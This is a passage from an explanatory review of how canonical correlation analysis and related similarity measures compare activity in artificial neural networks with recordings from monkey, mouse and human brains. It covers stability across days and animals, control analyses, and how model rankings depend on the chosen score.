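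For each monkey, they trained a regularized network, with penalties on large weights, high firing rates and complicated dynamics, and an unregularized one. The two reproduced the muscle activity equally well, with a normalized error of 7% for one monkey and 3% for the other. The researchers then averaged the neural activity over trials, took the 400 milliseconds before and after movement onset, and reduced the brain and network activity to ten components each so that CCA would not pick out directions with high correlation but little variance.

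For the monkey with 161 units, the ten canonical correlations with the regularized network averaged 0.74. Four other models scored between 0.49 and 0.59: the unpenalized network, an untrained network and two models whose units responded to movement variables such as hand velocity.

An average of about 0.5 is therefore weak evidence of similarity. Every model had at least one very high canonical correlation, because they all reproduced the change from preparation to movement. The networks' inputs also made some similarity likely, because Sussillo and colleagues took them from six principal components of the monkey's preparatory activity, and the comparison window included part of the preparation. The untrained network received such inputs too, so its score is a rough measure of the similarity that arises without training.

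The comparison with the velocity model is harder to interpret. The model's units depend on three movement variables and three preparatory ones. If the units respond linearly, the model contains only six independent signals, and its average over ten canonical correlations cannot exceed 0.6, however well those signals match the brain.

Two other results support the regularized network. In a separate training run, its similarity to the brain kept rising after its fit to the muscles had stopped improving, while the penalties continued to simplify its dynamics. An analysis without CCA tested how well simple oscillations described each system. The oscillations explained 60% of the change in neural activity over time, compared with 61% in the regularized network and 35% in the unpenalized one.

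Later work has kept much of this procedure. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* also compares networks and monkeys on ten principal components. It summarizes the canonical correlations by the area under their curve and resamples the recording sessions 10,000 times to estimate uncertainty.

### One brain on different days

Gallego and colleagues asked whether a monkey's latent dynamics stay the same as it repeats a familiar movement. Six monkeys reached from a central point to surrounding targets on 137 recording days in all, over periods from three weeks to about two years. Arrays of 96 electrodes recorded from premotor cortex, which helps plan movements, primary motor cortex, which sends commands toward the muscles, or somatosensory cortex, which receives feedback from the body. The researchers kept 15 principal components for premotor cortex, 10 for primary motor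 cortex and 8 for somatosensory cortex.

In the primary motor cortex of one monkey, the top four canonical correlations between days averaged 93% of their value between blocks of trials from the same day. Without CCA, the correlation between corresponding principal components was 38% of that same-day value. Other implants gave similar results, including one with recordings two years apart.

CCA can only raise these correlations, so the contrast between 93% and 38% is less informative than it looks. Principal components are already uncorrelated, so the correlations before alignment are the diagonal entries of Q_XᵀQ_Y. The correlations after alignment are its singular values, and the four largest always add up to at least as much as any four diagonal entries. The 93% is better evidence of stability because the same-day ceiling was also computed with CCA.

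Decoding provides a further test of the alignment, because CCA does not use hand movements. After alignment, a linear decoder trained on one day predicted hand velocity on later days almost as well as a decoder trained and tested on the same day. In premotor cortex, a classifier identified which of eight targets the monkey was about to reach for. Its accuracy was 73% within a day, 54% on another day after alignment, and 23% on another day without alignment; chance was 12.5%. The alignment requires trials matched by target, so the researcher must also know the targets on the new day.

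*Neural subspaces of imagined movements in parietal cortex remain stable* extends the method to two people who imagined moving an arm to follow a cursor. The recordings come from 143 days spread over 1,106 days for one participant and 73 days spread over 871 days for the other.

Stable latent dynamics do not imply that individual neurons are stable. The neurons might keep their roles for years, or they might drift while the population preserves the same patterns. If the drift amounts to an invertible linear map of the retained components, CCA gives the same score in both cases. Gallego and colleagues acknowledge that their method would not detect a linear change in the brain itself, and that the likelihood of such a change is hard to judge. Distinguishing these possibilities requires following the same neurons over time, as Jensen, Harpaz and colleagues (2022) did in *Long-term stability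 of single neuron activity in the motor system* with continuous recordings from motor cortex and striatum, a structure deep in the brain.

### Different animals

Safaie, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour*, applied the procedure to pairs of animals. They kept ten principal components, which captured about 60% of the variance, and averaged the top four canonical correlations. The table gives the lowest and highest average number of units per session among the animals or implants.

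| Recording | Animals | Units per session | Pairs of sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey motor cortex, reaching to eight targets | 3 | 63–277 | 126 |
| Monkey motor cortex, planning those reaches | 2 | 85–277 | 72 |
| Monkey motor cortex, sequences of varied reaches | 3 | 49–280 | 10 |
| Mouse motor cortex, reaching for a joystick | 4 | 55–98 | 13 |
| Mouse striatum, same task | 4 | 74–110 | 13 |

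For the monkeys reaching to eight targets, the correlations between animals were nearly as high as those within one session. The within-session value was a strict benchmark, set at the 99th percentile of 1,000 comparisons between random subsets of a session's trials. In the task with varied reaches, the researchers matched up to 29 kinds of movement between monkeys, and the similarity persisted when they kept only about 20 neurons.

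The correlations were lower in mice, whose movements also varied more. Pairs of sessions with more similar movements also had more similar latent dynamics. Correlations were as high in mouse striatum as in mouse motor cortex, although the two regions have very different cells and circuits and the striatum does not connect directly to the spinal cord.

Decoders also transferred between animals. A network trained on one monkey's aligned activity predicted another monkey's hand path almost as well as a network trained on the second monkey. To check for circularity, Safaie and colleagues used separate trials for aligning, training and testing, and the results barely changed. A classifier trained on one monkey's activity during planning could identify another monkey's intended target nearly as well as a classifier trained and tested on the same monkey. The animals were not yet moving, so feedback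 from similar limb movements cannot explain that result.

### Does smooth activity align too easily?

Activity in motor cortex changes smoothly during a reach, and the researchers smooth it further, keep its ten strongest components and often report only the best four correlations. Gallego and colleagues themselves raise the concern that CCA "might be too powerful" and make unstable dynamics look stable. Both groups ran controls that preserve some features of the data and disrupt others:

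| Control | Preserved | Disrupted | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply each trial's latent dynamics by a cosine wave | Grouping of trials by target | Time course within a trial | Gallego |
| Random surrogate data | Covariance across neurons and targets | Time course | Gallego |
| Simulate neurons from their responses to reach direction and speed | Each neuron's movement tuning | Other influences on its activity | Gallego |
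| Find the alignment from each trial's average activity | Arrangement of the targets | Timing within a trial | Both |
| Use random time windows and shuffled targets | Real neural activity | Match in both time and target | Safaie |
| Shuffle the kinds of reach | Timing relative to movement | Match between movements | Safaie |

All of these controls reduced the correlations, but some are more informative than others. Multiplying by the cosine reverses the sign of the activity in the middle half of each trial. The resulting drop shows that CCA cannot align every pair of signals, but not that it would detect a subtle change. Random time windows are a weak test because they remove the shared sequence of rest and movement along with everything specific to the reach. Shuffling the kinds of reach is a better test because it keeps that sequence, so the drop in correlation reflects what the animals'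 activity has in common during particular movements.

If neurons in both recordings respond to reach direction and speed, their activity should align to some extent even without shared dynamics. The simulated neurons tested this simpler explanation, and their activity did align, but less well than the real activity. A richer model of each neuron might reduce the difference. Gallego and colleagues reply that any model of independently tuned neurons would still be incomplete, because it leaves out common inputs and the connections between neurons.

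Safaie and colleagues also generated surrogate data designed to preserve covariances of the real activity, such as those across time, and these aligned less well than the real activity. The results were largely similar when they replaced CCA with Procrustes analysis, which does not whiten the data, so within the ten components the conclusion does not depend on whitening.

Another explanation is that similar movements require similar activity. Safaie and colleagues tested this by training recurrent networks to make the monkeys' reaches. For some networks, they added a training penalty on the sum of the four largest squared canonical correlations with an ordinary network. These networks still made accurate reaches, but their latent dynamics were less similar to those of the ordinary networks, so similar behavior does not guarantee similar dynamics.

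Safaie and colleagues attribute the similarity between animals to circuit constraints that a species inherits. Their networks offer only limited support for this. The networks' dynamics diverged only under an explicit penalty, and networks trained without it were more alike despite starting from different random weights. The networks shared a design and training method but had no evolutionary history, so the demands of the task could account for part of the similarity between animals. However, the unpenalized network of Sussillo and colleagues reproduced the muscle activity but matched the brain poorly, so the task alone does not determine the dynamics.

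CCA can also give a high score when the brain represents two conditions in different subspaces. *Progressively shifting patterns of co-modulation among premotor cortex neurons* compared activity while monkeys handled four objects with activity while they watched someone else handle them. The two conditions occupied distinct subspaces of the same neurons' activity. The researchers used CCA to test whether the trials with the four objects were related to one another in the same way in both conditions.

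### Vision in mice and humans

In vision research, a row usually represents an image or a movie frame. Williams and colleagues pooled neurons from many mice that had watched the same two-minute movie, and described each of 48 brain regions by 100 principal components over 1,600 frames. They measured the distances between regions, then represented each region as a point in a space of about 20 dimensions. For 95% of the pairs, the distance between the points differed from the measured distance between the regions by at most about 5%.

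The arrangement matched the anatomy. Cortical and subcortical regions separated along the main axis, and the layers of primary visual cortex lay close together. A regression on a region's position in the arrangement could also predict its place in the anatomical hierarchy, which runs from areas near the eye's input to areas that process that input later. The method had compared the regions without using their anatomy, so the activity itself contained information about brain structure.

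This analysis used the rotation-only angle, without whitening. It supports comparing regions by the geometry of their activity, but it doesn't show that CCA would recover the hierarchy. Full whitening would have raised the null baseline of mean squared CCA to at least 0.06, and probably higher because neighboring movie frames look alike.

For human vision, Shen, Conwell and Bonner (2024), in *High-dimensional alignment of neural networks and visual cortex*, replaced the single score with a spectrum of correlations. They used brain scans of eight people who had each seen 10,000 photographs, and compared them with ResNet50, a network trained to classify images. The method has three steps:

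1. On a training set of images, compute XᵀY, the covariances between network features and voxels.
2. Use its singular value decomposition to find pairs of directions, one in the network and one in the brain, in order of how strongly they vary together.
3. Project new images onto each pair and calculate the correlation.

Unlike CCA, this method does not whiten the data before the decomposition. In the worked example, where X = [x₁, x₂] and Y = [10u, 0.1x₂], the first pair is x₁ with u and the second is x₂ with 0.1x₂, so the spectrum is 0.8 followed by 1. After the remix, the same two correlations appear in the opposite order. Variance therefore affects the order of the pairs, but not a pair's correlation once the method has found it.

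The network and the brain were reliably correlated along thousands of dimensions. They shared more dimensions in early visual areas (V1 to V4) than in the later areas that help people recognize objects. Many dimensions late in the spectrum have little variance and would contribute almost nothing to RSA or to average voxel prediction accuracy. The correlations were measured on new images, so overfitting to the training images cannot explain them. This is good evidence that some low-variance dimensions carry signal in brain scans, though it doesn't justify giving all of them equal weight.

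The spectrum of correlations also showed differences that an average could hide. Along the strongest dimensions, all the network's layers matched a brain area about equally well. Along weaker ones, only the best-matching layer still had reliable correlations. That layer was earlier in the network for V1 to V4 and deeper for the later areas.

Shen and colleagues then reduced the network's activity in two ways, using 5,000 images. Reducing the activity's detail about position in the image greatly weakened its match with V1 to V4 but barely affected its match with the later areas. Reducing the number of channels, which detect different visual features, weakened the match with the later areas much more than the match with V1 to V4.

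### Rankings of models change with the score

Many studies reduce the comparison to one number per model and rank the models by it. *Only Brains Align with Brains* cites two 2024 studies, by Soni and colleagues and by Ahlert and colleagues, for the finding that different scores give inconsistent rankings. According to the title of Soni and colleagues' study, conclusions about similarity between networks and brains are "profoundly impacted by the similarity measure".

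*Only Brains Align with Brains* compares 47 vision models with brain scans of ten people who watched short video clips. The best family of models under both RSA and ridge regression was V-JEPA 2, which learns from video without labels. In most brain regions, however, several very different models were statistically hard to distinguish from the best one, so small differences in rank mean little.

The two scores differed more on how close the models were to the brain. With ridge regression, the best models predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did in almost every region. RSA showed no comparable sign that models had reached this level. A further test measured how similar each region was to every other region. These patterns of similarity were very stable between people, but even highly ranked models often failed to reproduce them.

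CCA is largely missing from these comparisons. *Only Brains Align with Brains* does not use it, and Wu and colleagues left SVCCA and PWCCA out of their brain analysis. Among the remaining scores, RSA and linear CKA best recovered the known order of visual areas across four people, while more flexible mappings did worse.

Wu and colleagues included the CCA variants SVCCA and PWCCA when they compared vision models. The two gave similar results to each other but agreed less with the other scores, and neither produced stable groups of models. A ranking by CCA might therefore differ considerably from one by RSA or linear CKA, but this comparison between models does not establish how the ranking would change for brains.

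A similarity score between a model and a brain is easier to interpret alongside the same score between two brains. Feather and colleagues propose that a model should count as matching the brain only if it differs from individual brains no more than they differ from one another. They don't specify which score to use, so each score gives a separate test. They report that models reach about 90% of the similarity between animals on common benchmarks for object recognition in monkeys, but the best models fall far short of it in a frontal area of the monkey brain. Safaie and colleagues' comparisons between monkeys could provide a similar reference for network models of motor cortex, provided that the tasks, time windows and number of components are the same.
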